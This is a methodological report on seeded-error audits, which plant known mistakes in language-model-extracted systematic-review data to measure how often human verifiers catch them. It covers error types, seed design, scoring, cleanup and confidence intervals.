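# Seeded-error audits: measuring whether people really check data extracted by AI

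## Human checking of AI-extracted data, and why its quality is hard to see

A seeded-error audit tests how well a person checks a machine's work. The auditor plants wrong values among the machine's outputs, keeps a record of the right ones, and counts how many of the planted errors the person catches. Airports run tests of this kind on baggage X-ray screeners. This report is about their use in research synthesis, where teams that summarise published studies now often have a language model extract the data from each study and a person verify it.

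Such a team usually produces a systematic review, which summarizes the research on one question using a method fixed in advance so that others can repeat it. The team searches the databases, discards the studies that don't fit, copies the relevant data out of the rest and combines them. Clinical guidelines and decisions about which treatments insurers pay for rely on the results. A single review takes 6 to 16 months and costs about $141,000, according to estimates cited in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026).

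Data extraction means transcribing data from the original studies into standardised tables (Gartlehner, 2025, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*). Each data item, such as the number of patients in the treatment group, is a field. Some fields need only copying and others need arithmetic, as when a trial reports how many men took part and the reviewer wants the number of women. People make extraction errors fairly often. An earlier version of the talk, with the same title (Gartlehner, 2024), gives an example in which a human extractor entered 39.6% as the share of women in a placebo group. The right figure was 60.4%, so the extractor had almost certainly entered the share of men. One wrong sample size can pass into the pooled result and from there into a clinical recommendation (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026, *EviStreams*).

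### Two extractors, or an extractor and a verifier

The traditional safeguard is to have two people independently extract data from the same study and then compare their entries. Mistakes usually show up as disagreements, because two people rarely make the same one. Cinar and colleagues took their human benchmark from a review of 536 papers on Covid-19 simulation models, in which the paired extractors agreed on average only 74% of the time. A third reviewer went back to the paper to settle every disagreement, so a large share of the entries were routinely rechecked.

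Cochrane, whose handbook sets the standard for reviews in medicine, requires two people to extract outcome data independently and calls this highly desirable for all other data. Teams short of money or time have one person extract the data and another verify it, which is cheaper but somewhat less accurate. Gartlehner gives error rates from older studies of human extraction: 34–36% for one person working alone, 16–24% when another person verifies, and 14–16% for two independent extractors. These ranges come from different studies that counted errors differently, so the small gap between verification and double extraction is weak evidence of a real difference.

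The AI-assisted workflow uses the cheaper arrangement, with a language model as the extractor. A person, the verifier, then checks the model's values against the source study. This saves a good deal of typing, but nobody reads the study independently of the model's values. When a verifier leaves a field unchanged, the dataset looks the same whether they confirmed the number in the paper or skipped it. An extractor who starts with an empty form and skips a field leaves a visible blank.

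Some teams try to combine AI extraction with double review. In EviStreams, the platform that Kosuri and colleagues built for dental guidelines, two reviewers complete the same form without seeing each other's entries, and a third person resolves conflicts. But both reviewers start from the same value, filled in by the model. If both accept a wrong value, the platform marks the field as agreed and the adjudicator has no conflict to resolve. Kosuri and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can't see each other's entries but can see the model's. The reviewers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had extracted the data without seeing a suggestion.

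The worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Even a diligent verifier who has just confirmed two hundred correct values has reason to expect the next one to be correct, and will probably check it less carefully.

A verifier has genuinely checked a value only if they would have responded differently had it been wrong. Spending a long time on the field isn't enough. Verification comes in degrees and depends on the error, so a verifier may notice a mean age of 430 but miss a plausible number from the wrong treatment group. Showing the supporting passage beside each value, as EviStreams does, makes checking faster, but a verifier who only confirms that the number appears in the passage will still approve a number quoted accurately from the wrong part of the paper.

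### The study within six reviews

The best-known test of the AI-assisted workflow under working conditions is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025). The researchers ran it inside six ongoing systematic reviews, on subjects from hospital infections to bereavement support. Two teams extracted data from the same studies. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another verified it. In the AI-assisted team, Anthropic's language model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. Adjudicators who didn't know which team had produced which values compared the two datasets and settled discrepancies by checking the articles.

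The reviews yielded 9,341 fields from 63 studies, and the two datasets agreed on 77.2% of them. Measured against the adjudicators' reference standard, the AI-assisted data were 91.0% accurate and the human-only data 89.0%. Major errors, which could lead to a false conclusion if left uncorrected, affected 2.5% of fields in the AI-assisted data and 2.7% in the human-only data. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap, so the methods were about level on major errors. The AI-assisted team saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Gartlehner reports median times of 125 minutes for the human-only team and 84 minutes for the AI-assisted team.

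Gartlehner and colleagues state two limits of their study. Deciding whether two entries agreed and how serious an error was involved subjective judgement, and the teams found it hard to track their time consistently. The human-only team used one extractor and one verifier, so the study also doesn't compare AI assistance with the independent double extraction that Cochrane requires for outcomes. If the adjudicators opened the articles only where the teams differed, as the slides suggest, a wrong value that both teams had recorded would have counted as right.

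After a person had verified all the AI-assisted data, 9.0% of fields were still wrong. That is about 840 fields, roughly 230 of them with major errors. Missing data made up the largest part, and a verifier has to search for these errors because there is no wrong value on the screen to question. The 91.0% accuracy is the combined result of the model and the verifier, so neither the remaining errors nor the better result than the human-only team shows how well the verifiers checked.

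### How accurate newer models are

That study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Gartlehner had warned that a model may well be replaced before its evaluation is finished. The protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) describes a plan to run much the same two-team comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials, but there are no results yet.

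Studies from 2026 report a range of accuracy figures for newer models working without a verifier. At the high end, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, gave seven models an expert-written prompt and 18 laboratory papers on how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the values right, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 90.6%. Across all seven models, the binding constants were right in at least 99% of cases, but the models correctly identified the biological preparation that a constant belonged to only 80.7% of the time. Over five runs of the same prompt, 19.2% of values were right in some runs and wrong in others.

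Other tests found lower accuracy. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, had the two models extract 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery. Each model was fully correct in about 85% of fields, and in 82% both were. They also report that at least one model was right in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their table add up to 88%. Cinar and colleagues measured 81.7% accuracy for GPT-5 on their 536 modelling papers, with individual fields ranging from 32% to 100%.

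Kosuri and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four sets of clinical studies and measured F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of available values that the model found. The three models scored close to one another, and scores varied far more with the choice of papers and forms.

Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, report the lowest figure. They tested a commercial review platform on a review of the costs of pancreatic cancer and found 72.9% of its extractions correct on average and 13.4% plainly incorrect. In the cost fields, a main focus of the review, a quarter of the extractions were incorrect. Elicit, which sells review software, claims the highest figure, 96%, for its own product in a test across 994 Cochrane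 reviews.

Published scores range from about 73% to 96%, and some of that spread comes from the scoring rules and the reference data rather than the models. Vivekanantha and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct only if it had every required detail, such as the standard deviation as well as the mean. Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 discrepancies from studies chosen mostly for low scores. They traced 68% to mistakes in the reference data, differing conventions or the scoring, and only 30% to real errors by the model.

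Published results are also biased in the models' favor. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, examined 229 studies that tested language models on review tasks. In 99.8% of the tasks, the researchers didn't report locking the test set before they tuned their prompts, which is the basic protection against tuning a prompt to the papers later used to score it. Kosuri and colleagues, for example, refined their field instructions on papers from the same collections they used for scoring.

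Nobody in this literature proposes removing human checkers. In *Comparison of GPT-5 Models for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Data Extraction*, Farraia, Shree and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 took under five minutes per trial, compared with more than an hour for a human, but still concluded that the model's output needs full human validation.

### Why final accuracy hides the checking

If a model gets 5% of a review's 1,000 fields wrong, which is near the good end of the published range, the verifier receives 50 wrong values. A verifier who approves everything without looking delivers a dataset that is 95% accurate. One who catches 80% of the errors fixes 40 of them and delivers a dataset that is 99% accurate. Both results would look respectable, although the first verifier checked nothing.

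If the model's error rate is *e* and the verifier's detection rate (the share of wrong values that they flag or correct) is *d*, the finished dataset's accuracy is 1 − *e*(1 − *d*). This assumes that the verifier corrects every error they catch and never changes a correct value. The dataset is then *e* × *d* more accurate than if the verifier had done nothing, and this difference shrinks in proportion to the model's error rate.

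| Model's error rate | Wrong fields in 1,000 | Accuracy if the verifier checks nothing | Accuracy if the verifier catches 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 85% | 97% | 12 points |
| 5% | 50 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 2% | 20 | 98% | 99.6% | 1.6 points |
| 1% | 10 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 points |

If a model is wrong 15% of the time, idle checking is noticed quickly because people who use the data keep finding errors. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, idle checking may never be noticed. If a team leader re-extracts 100 random fields from the finished dataset, the chance that all 100 are correct is 37% with the idle verifier and 82% with the careful one. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence of which verifier the team has.

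Mistakes in the reference data make this worse, because a difference of 0.8 points can't be trusted when the reference data are off by several points. Gartlehner reports that in the ten-trial pilot before the study within six reviews, comparison with Claude's output revealed 21 minor errors in a human reference set of 160 fields. Romanov and colleagues also found errors in their reference data after noticing that nearly all the models differed from it in the same places.

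The accuracy of the final dataset also doesn't show how well people checked it. A dataset that is 99% accurate could come from a model with a 1% error rate and a verifier who did nothing, from a 5% error rate and a verifier who caught 80% of the errors, or from a 10% error rate and a verifier who caught 90%. To tell these apart, one needs the model's error rate on these particular papers and fields, because a rate measured elsewhere can be far off. In the Gartlehner studies, Claude alone was 96.3% accurate in the pilot, on 16 fields from ten trials, but Claude and a verifier together reached only 91.0% in the six reviews. The reviews most likely contained harder material than the pilot's well-reported drug trials, since applying the pilot figure to them would imply that the human check made the data worse. If Claude's error rate on the reviews was 18%, the verifiers caught half of its errors,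 and if it was 9%, they caught none.

Checking can matter even when the model is right 99% of the time, though for some fields it hardly does. In every row of the table, the idle verifier leaves five times as many errors as the careful one. Real errors also cluster in difficult fields, such as the costs in the pancreatic cancer review, and those are often the fields that the review exists to report. A team may switch models or move to a literature of badly scanned papers from the 1980s, and the error rate can then jump even if nobody changes how they check. The only way to observe whether the verifier would catch the extra errors is to know which values were wrong before the verifier saw them.

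## How to build a seeded-error audit, step by step

Software testers had the same difficulty. A tester who finds 24 bugs in a program can't tell from that whether 6 remain or 600. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested adding bugs to a program, keeping a secret record of them and seeing how many the programmer found, mainly to train and motivate programmers. He took the idea from radar stations, where operators watched for very rare events for eight hours at a stretch. The system showed them artificial aircraft, which kept them alert and measured how well they were doing.

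Harlan Mills of IBM, who is usually credited with error seeding, made it a statistical method in 1972. If testers find *s* of *S* planted bugs and *n* real ones, the program started with roughly *n* × *S* / *s* real bugs. A team that finds 40 of 50 planted bugs and 24 real ones would estimate 30 real bugs in total, with about six of them still unfound.

This only works if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a test of that assumption on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions of the programs, each with one planted error. Some planted errors were very hard to find, as were some real ones, which supports the assumption. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, and planted errors occasionally corrected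 real ones. Both problems also arise in data extraction.

Companies that pay online workers to label data use a similar method. They mix in "gold" questions, whose answers they already know, and use them to judge each worker. Gold questions are expensive because experts usually write them. In 2011 Oleson and colleagues described a cheaper kind, programmatic gold, which is made by altering correctly answered items so that each contains a known error. A seeded-error audit alters a model's extracted data in much the same way.

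Take an imaginary review team with 60 trials and a form of 40 fields per trial. The model fills in all 2,400 fields, and three verifiers check 20 trials each. An auditor who does none of the verifying will plant 100 seeded errors, or seeds. (The number a team needs depends on how precise an answer it wants.)

### Logging the model's real errors

The auditor starts by listing mistakes the model actually makes on this form. The team runs the model on ten more trials that it didn't use to tune the model's instructions, and someone who hasn't seen the output extracts the same 400 fields by hand. Wherever the two disagree, the auditor checks the paper. Say she finds that the model got 25 fields wrong, or 6.25%. For each error, she records the correct value, the wrong value, where in the paper the wrong value came from, and the type of mistake.

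Published error counts are a poor substitute because the mix of error types varies so much between studies. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, a benchmark of language models on data extraction, 87.8% of the errors were missing fields and 10.3% were wrong values. Omissions were much less common in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026), which compared ChatGPT with manual extraction on 120 fields from five hospital studies. Of the 21 discrepancies, 13 were misclassifications and three were omissions.

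Those two studies used different papers and forms, but the software also affects which errors occur. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) compares two automated methods on the same 839 records. Wrong values made up 69% of one method's disagreements with the reference, while blanks made up 66% of the other's. The task was tidying descriptive labels on biomedical data, which is quite different from extracting trial results, but a team extracting trial results probably also needs a new log when it changes its model.

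Different models also make errors in different parts of a paper. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, ran ChatGPT and Elicit on the same 30 articles. Of the errors that only one tool made, 70% of ChatGPT's were in running text, while about two-thirds of Elicit's were in tables. The two tools made only one identical error.

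The proportions matter because the overall detection rate averages over error types. Suppose verifiers catch 90% of swapped treatment arms and 40% of wrongly blank fields. If the auditor plants equal numbers of each, the detection rate is 65%. But if nine in ten of the model's real errors are blanks and the rest are swapped arms, the team would catch only 45% of them.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a software-testing textbook chapter, likewise argues that the share of planted faults a test catches is meaningful only if each type of fault is as common among the planted faults as among the real ones. The chapter calls that assumption implausible for software. A review team can estimate these proportions better than most programmers can, because it can log errors that the same model made on the same form. But a log of 25 errors still gives imprecise estimates. If a type appears three times,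 its true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The auditor should therefore report a score for each type as well as an overall score, so that she can reweight the overall score when the log improves.

An auditor sometimes has good reason to depart from the natural mix of errors. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of financial documents with planted errors. In 50 real documents, 17.8% of errors were of the hardest kind, which took reasoning across paragraphs to find. They raised that share to 26.8% in their collection to balance the types. An auditor who does the same learns more about how people handle hard errors, but she can't quote the raw overall detection rate as if it described ordinary work.

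### The errors to copy

The simplest type of error is a field that the model marks "not reported" although the paper gives the value. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) found this error more often than any other across 20 studies. To plant one, the auditor replaces a correct value with "not reported" and removes the supporting passage if the platform shows one.

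Partial omissions belong here too, since most of the imperfect answers that Vivekanantha and colleagues saw were incomplete, for example because they left out the interquartile range. Models also confuse "not reported" with "not applicable", which some forms treat as separate answers. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well models judge whether trial reports follow CONSORT, a checklist of what such reports should contain. When a report didn't mention an item such as a change to the methods, the models often answered that the item didn't apply, although the right answer was that the report had failed to comply.

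Another common error is a real number from the wrong place. When the tool that Sercombe and colleagues tested entered false data, the data usually came from elsewhere in the paper, such as the baseline sample where the form asked for the follow-up sample. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a language-model pipeline for whole reviews, reports that the pipeline sometimes read the wrong table or confused the intention-to-treat population (everyone randomised) with the per-protocol population (those who followed the treatment plan). These errors make good seeds because a verifier who only searches the paper for the number will find it and may accept it.

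Swapping treatment arms is one way to put the right number in the wrong place. In one example from the data-extraction benchmark, a model gave 32 as the size of a control group that had 17 patients. Vivekanantha and colleagues also saw models attach surgical details to the first operation instead of the repeat. If the log contains a complete swap, with each arm's result entered under the other, it is worth planting because it reverses the direction of the effect.

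A standard error entered as a standard deviation looks harmless but can badly distort a pooled result. The standard deviation describes how much patients differ from one another, and the standard error describes how uncertain the average is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so for 100 patients with a standard deviation of 14, it is 1.4. Simple pooling methods weight each trial by the inverse of its variance, so if the mistake is made in both arms of a trial with 100 patients per arm, the trial gets 100 times the weight it should. Reviewers have long known that people make this mistake. The error analyses of language models described here don't count it separately, so an auditor should plant it only if her own log shows that the model makes it.

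The last type is a real quotation attached to the wrong value. In the CONSORT study, models frequently cited a passage on how researchers generated the random sequence as evidence of allocation concealment. Concealment is a separate safeguard that keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. The error is easy to miss because the quotation is accurate and its subject is closely related.

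Invented values are rarer. Helms Andersen and colleagues found incorrect values in seven of 180 extractions, and five of those seven included a number that appeared nowhere in the article. A verifier can catch such an error with a text search, so an audit full of invented numbers would overstate how well the verifiers check.

In the imaginary review, each of the 25 logged errors becomes the model for four seeds:

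| Error type | What the paper gives | What the auditor enters | Errors in the log | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value present but marked missing | Median follow-up of 18 months | Not reported | 10 | 40 |
| Number from the wrong time point or population | 212 patients at baseline, 187 at follow-up | 212 at follow-up | 6 | 24 |
| Treatment arms swapped | 31 deaths with treatment, 44 without | 44 with treatment, 31 without | 3 | 12 |
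| Standard error given as standard deviation | Standard deviation 14, standard error 1.4 | Standard deviation 1.4 | 3 | 12 |
| Real quotation, wrong value | A computer-generated random sequence, with nothing on concealment | Allocation concealment: adequate | 3 | 12 |

Each swap alters two fields, so the 100 seeds change 112 fields.

### Choosing fields with certain answers

To be sure a planted value is wrong, the auditor needs a record of the correct one. She can't safely copy it from existing human extractions, because they contain mistakes too. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, the reference data came from at least two human reviewers, and the researchers still had to go back to the publications to correct mistakes in it.

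The auditor draws 125 candidate fields from across the 60 trials, and a colleague who can't see the model's answers looks each one up. Given the error rate in the log, about eight will be real errors by the model. Suppose another 12 are unclear, because the abstract and the results table disagree or the form's definition is vague. That leaves about 105 fields where the model and the colleague agree and the paper is clear, enough for 100 seeds and a few spares.

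The auditor can leave the eight real errors in place and record their correct values. These errors are then a useful comparison for the planted ones, because they are real and known in advance.

Loose definitions cause more trouble than careless reading. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained people independently labelled whether articles met criteria such as data sharing. An audit later corrected about a third of the data-sharing labels it examined, because of disagreement over what counted as sharing. If an auditor seeds errors in a field defined this loosely, she may end up scoring the verifier's interpretation against her own.

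Researchers who plant errors in whole papers face the same problem. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference, because a checker that found a paper's own mistake instead of the planted one would appear to have failed. Even good sources can contain errors. The textbook chapter on fault-based testing uses as its example a program that one of the writers used regularly and believed correct, but they found a real bug in it while preparing the example.

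Seeding errors only in clear fields will probably make the detection rate too high. The fields that the auditor discards as unclear are often the ones where the model errs most, so the remaining seeds are in easier fields. She can keep some of the difficult fields by having two people determine the value independently before she seeds them, but this doesn't work where the paper itself supports two answers.

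### Making and placing the changes

A good seed changes exactly one fact in a verified case. Lavinda (2026) sets this rule in *Known Good, Known Bad* for testing whether ChatGPT notices errors in chemistry results. If the wording changes too, you can't tell which change the checker reacted to. Her own pilot broke the rule in places, once by adding a claim about purity along with the altered fact. In an extraction table, the same mistake would be a seed with two decimal places in a column where the model always gives one.

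Two further criteria from the software chapter also work well for extracted data. In software, a planted fault is valid if the program still compiles, and useful if only a few tests expose it. In extracted data, a seed is valid if it passes the platform's automatic checks. A mean age of 212 isn't valid, because it would test the range check rather than the verifier. A seed is useful if a quick glance won't reveal it.

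If the platform shows a supporting passage, the seeded error needs a believable one. The false follow-up figure of 212 should appear with the sentence about baseline enrolment, because the model would have shown that sentence if it had made this mistake. If the auditor leaves the original sentence about 187 patients beside the false figure, the error will be much easier to catch than the one she logged.

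Auditors can use a language model to draft seeds. He et al. had GPT-4o write errors based on examples that finance experts had seen in real documents. GPT-4o then checked whether each error fitted its context, and five human experts reviewed the ones that remained, removing any that caused another, unintended error. For an audit with 100 seeds, writing them by hand may be quicker.

A model shouldn't make the final decisions about the answer key. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately put errors in a review's extraction table and asked a language model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells that the researchers had corrupted by swapping columns and rows. It also cited page numbers for the swapped values.

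The auditor then places the seeds at random, subject to two limits. Each verifier should get 33 or 34 seeds, and each kind of field should get seeds in proportion to the model's actual errors. In one of Sercombe and colleagues' two reviews, the tool agreed with the human reviewer on about 91% of study characteristics but only 77.5% of statistical results, so spreading seeds evenly over a form would put too many in the easy fields. If 15 of the 25 logged errors were in results fields, 60 of the 100 seeds should go there.

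Beyond that, she should place the seeds at random. If every trial had one or two, a verifier who noticed the pattern could stop looking after finding one. With random placement, about 11 of the 60 trials will have no seeds and about five will have four or more.

Seeding also makes errors more common than verifiers would normally find them. At the error rate in the log, the 2,400 fields hold about 150 real errors, and the seeds raise the share of wrong fields from about 6% to about 11%. People tend to miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones (the prevalence effect), so verifiers may catch a larger share of errors in a heavily seeded dataset than they usually would. The effect would be larger for a team with a more accurate model. If only 1% of the fields were wrong to begin with, 100 seeds would multiply the number of errors about fivefold.

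Many platforms keep an edit history, so a verifier could spot a seeded error by seeing that someone had changed the field. The auditor should therefore put the errors into the model's output file before anyone loads it into the platform. She should also check that the seeded fields have the same format as the rest, including the units and, if the tool shows them, the confidence scores.

The key is a file with one line per altered field, giving the trial, the field, the model's original value, the confirmed right value with its page number, the planted value and the error type. The person who holds it must not verify any data in the review, so in a small team it may have to be a librarian or a colleague on another project. A second person should know where the key is, because if the auditor falls ill, the team will have no list of the 100 plausible errors in the dataset. The project lead must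 also know that an audit is running, so that nobody analyses the data before the planted errors are removed. Whether to tell the verifiers is a separate decision that affects how they behave.

### Scoring the responses

The auditor should write the scoring rules before seeing any responses, because awkward cases are common enough to shift the result. Lavinda's pilot shows why detecting an error and repairing it need separate scores. In one case she altered the scale of the experiment, and ChatGPT missed the problem until she told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It then recognised the error but applied a conclusion from the faulty figures to the corrected ones. Human verifiers can also spot a wrong number and then copy its replacement from the wrong row.

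Suppose the three verifiers respond to the 100 seeds like this:

| Verifier's response | Seeds | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the planted value with the right one | 61 | Yes | Yes |
| Flags it without entering a correction | 8 | Yes | No |
| Replaces it with another wrong value | 5 | Yes | No |
| Leaves it unchanged | 23 | No | No |
| The planted value turns out to be right, or as defensible as the key | 3 | Excluded | Excluded |

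The detection rate is 74 out of 97, or 76%, and the repair rate is 61 out of 97, or 63%. An auditor who counted only correct repairs as detections would report a detection rate of 63%, and readers would think the verifiers were less attentive than they were.

A flag without a correction should count as a detection, because the verifier has rejected the value. But if nobody on the team is responsible for resolving flags, those eight errors stay in the dataset.

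Changing a seeded error to another wrong value also counts as a detection if the verifier changed the substance, for example from 212 to 178 when the right figure was 187. Changing 212 to "212 patients" does not count, because it alters only the wording. If the seeded error swaps values between two arms, a verifier who corrects only one arm has detected the error but not repaired it.

It is also better to count each swap as one error than to count every wrong cell, because a couple of swaps can otherwise dominate the result. In the deliberately damaged extraction table, one column swap and one row swap produced 40 of the 61 wrong cells.

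A seed can turn out to be correct. The model and the colleague who confirmed its value may have made the same mistake, and the planted value may happen to be the true one, as occasionally happened in the Pascal experiment. More often, the paper gives two values, such as 44 deaths in the abstract and 41 in a table, and the colleague saw only one of them. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a similar problem, the equivalent mutant, which is a planted change that makes no difference to how the program behaves. The paper leaves equivalent mutants out of the calculation, and the auditor should likewise exclude correct seeds from both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

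However, verifiers will dispute the seeds they missed but not the ones they caught. If she rechecks only the disputed seeds, she will throw out only misses, which will inflate the detection rate. It is better to recheck all 100 against the papers before looking at who caught what.

The detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a verifier who flagged every field would detect every seeded error. The auditor therefore looks at the changes verifiers made to fields she hadn't altered, and checks each one against the paper to see whether it corrected a real error or replaced a correct value. If there are too many to check, a random sample will give a fair estimate.

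### Removing the seeds

After scoring, the auditor enters the confirmed correct value in every seeded field, whatever the verifier did there. She does the same for the eight real errors she left in place. A script then compares the dataset with the key and lists any fields that differ, and nobody runs an analysis until the list is empty.

Keeping the seeds out of the main dataset is safer. The verifiers work on a seeded copy, and the team transfers only the verifiers' changes to unseeded fields into the main version. Seeds can then end up in the final data only if someone uses the wrong file.

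The audit could otherwise do serious harm. In the example, 36 of the 97 valid seeds are still wrong when the verifiers finish, unless somebody resolves the flagged fields. These seeds would leave at least 1.5% of the fields wrong, on top of the model's remaining errors, and they are unusually hard to find because the auditor chose them to look plausible and pass the automatic checks.

*MetaRigor* (2026), which compares several automated systems for meta-analysis, gives an example of how such an error can go unnoticed. SELECT2, a trial of surgical clot removal for stroke, reported deaths both during the hospital stay and within 90 days. The review needed the 90-day figures, which were 68 of 177 patients in the clot-removal group and 71 of 171 in the comparison group. One system, OpenHands CLI, entered the hospital figures instead, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174.

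The ratio of the two death rates is about 0.93 with either set of numbers, so the pooled result might look normal. But the death rate in the clot-removal group falls from 38% to 24%, and a guideline panel that used that figure to tell patients their chances would be badly wrong. Errors can also carry over into later stages of a system. For another trial, the meta-pipe system recorded 58 patients who had died or needed constant care, when the reference figure was 36, and the mistake carried through to its later stages.

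Automated pipelines like that one are especially risky during an audit because they can pass a planted value on to the analysis before anyone has verified it. The team should switch off exports while the seeds are in place and find out afterwards whether anyone took a copy, because a false number can remain in an emailed interim table or a draft slide long after the seeds are removed from the dataset.

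Finally, the auditor shows each verifier their own seeds, with the right value and its place in the paper. Verifiers may find mistakes in the key that she missed, and they can tell her which seeds looked fake. She also asks how they worked. If all three missed most of the wrongly blank fields, the team's instructions may cover confirming the values on the screen but not searching for missing ones. The team can correct the instructions in an afternoon.

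The team adds the real errors that the verifiers caught to the log. If they caught half of the expected 150, the next audit starts with 100 examples instead of 25. But the log now leans towards errors that people notice, because it leaves out the ones they missed. The team still needs someone to extract a few trials from scratch each time, or the seeds will get easier to catch with every audit.

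## What a detection rate says, and how many planted errors it takes

The three verifiers in the imaginary review caught 74 of 97 valid seeds, a detection rate of 76%. With 97 different errors of the same kinds, they would probably have caught a few more or a few fewer. The team wants to know the true rate, the share the verifiers would catch over an endless supply of such errors. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and here it runs from 67% to 84%.

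To calculate it, let *S* be the number of valid seeds, *s* the number the verifiers caught, *d* = *s*/*S* the observed rate and *p* the true rate. From one audit to the next, *d* varies around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*S*). The Wilson interval contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for *p* gives its two ends:

(*d* + 1.92/*S* ± 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*S* + 0.96/*S*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*S*)

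Introductory courses usually teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is *d* ± 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*S*). It is unreliable in small audits. For a verifier who catches 8 of 10 seeds, it gives 55% to 105%, although a detection rate can't exceed 100%. For one who catches all ten, it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson intervals are 49% to 94% and 72% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald formula's problems are far more persistent than textbooks suggest, and they recommend Wilson's for small samples.

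The table shows how the interval narrows when verifiers catch 80% of the seeds:

| Seeds planted | Seeds caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many seeds. Ten seeds are too few to distinguish a team that misses half the errors from one that misses almost none, but a hundred are enough. Beyond a hundred, the added precision is small compared with the work of planting and removing more seeds.

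### Comparing one verifier with another

Suppose the three verifiers caught 27 of 33, 25 of 32 and 22 of 32 planted errors, or 82%, 78% and 69%. The best and worst scores are 13 points apart, which is about the average gap that chance alone would produce if all three had a true detection rate of 76%. The gap alone therefore gives a project lead little reason to reprimand the third verifier.

The number of seeds needed to compare two people depends on the gap between their true rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. By the usual convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of finding one that is. If *p̄* is the average of the two rates, each verifier needs

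(1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

seeds. For true rates of 70% and 90%, this comes to 62 each. Three verifiers would need 186 seeds, which is more than the roughly 150 errors the model made itself in the whole review. With 33 seeds each, the audit would detect a gap that large only about half the time. Smaller gaps are out of reach for most teams, since telling 80% from 90% takes 199 seeds per person.

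Very large gaps between verifiers are easier to see. About 20 planted errors each are enough to separate a verifier who catches half of them from one who catches 90%. Someone who catches only 5 of 33 almost certainly has a true rate below about a third. So a small team can use one audit to judge its checking as a whole and to notice a person who is barely checking, but it shouldn't use the scores to rank people.

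A team that wants individual scores can combine results from several audits, if it assumes that each person's checking stayed much the same between them. Airports face the same problem with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into real baggage X-rays. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) also recommend aggregating the data.

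### Seeds in the same paper

These formulas treat every seed as independent, so they overstate how much evidence the seeds provide. A tired verifier working from a badly scanned trial may miss all three of its seeds for the same reason. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two seeds in the same paper are no more likely to share an outcome than two seeds in different papers, and 1 if verifiers always catch all the seeds in a paper or none. If each paper has *m* seeds, *S* seeds provide only as much information as *S* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

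*ρ* is unknown before the first audit, but 0.1 is a reasonable value to try. At that value, 100 seeds planted in ten papers give as much information as about 53 independent seeds. If the auditor instead scatters them at random over the papers from 60 trials, the average seed shares its paper with only 1.65 others, and the 100 give as much information as about 86 independent seeds. This is a good reason to spread seeds widely, even though it means opening more papers.

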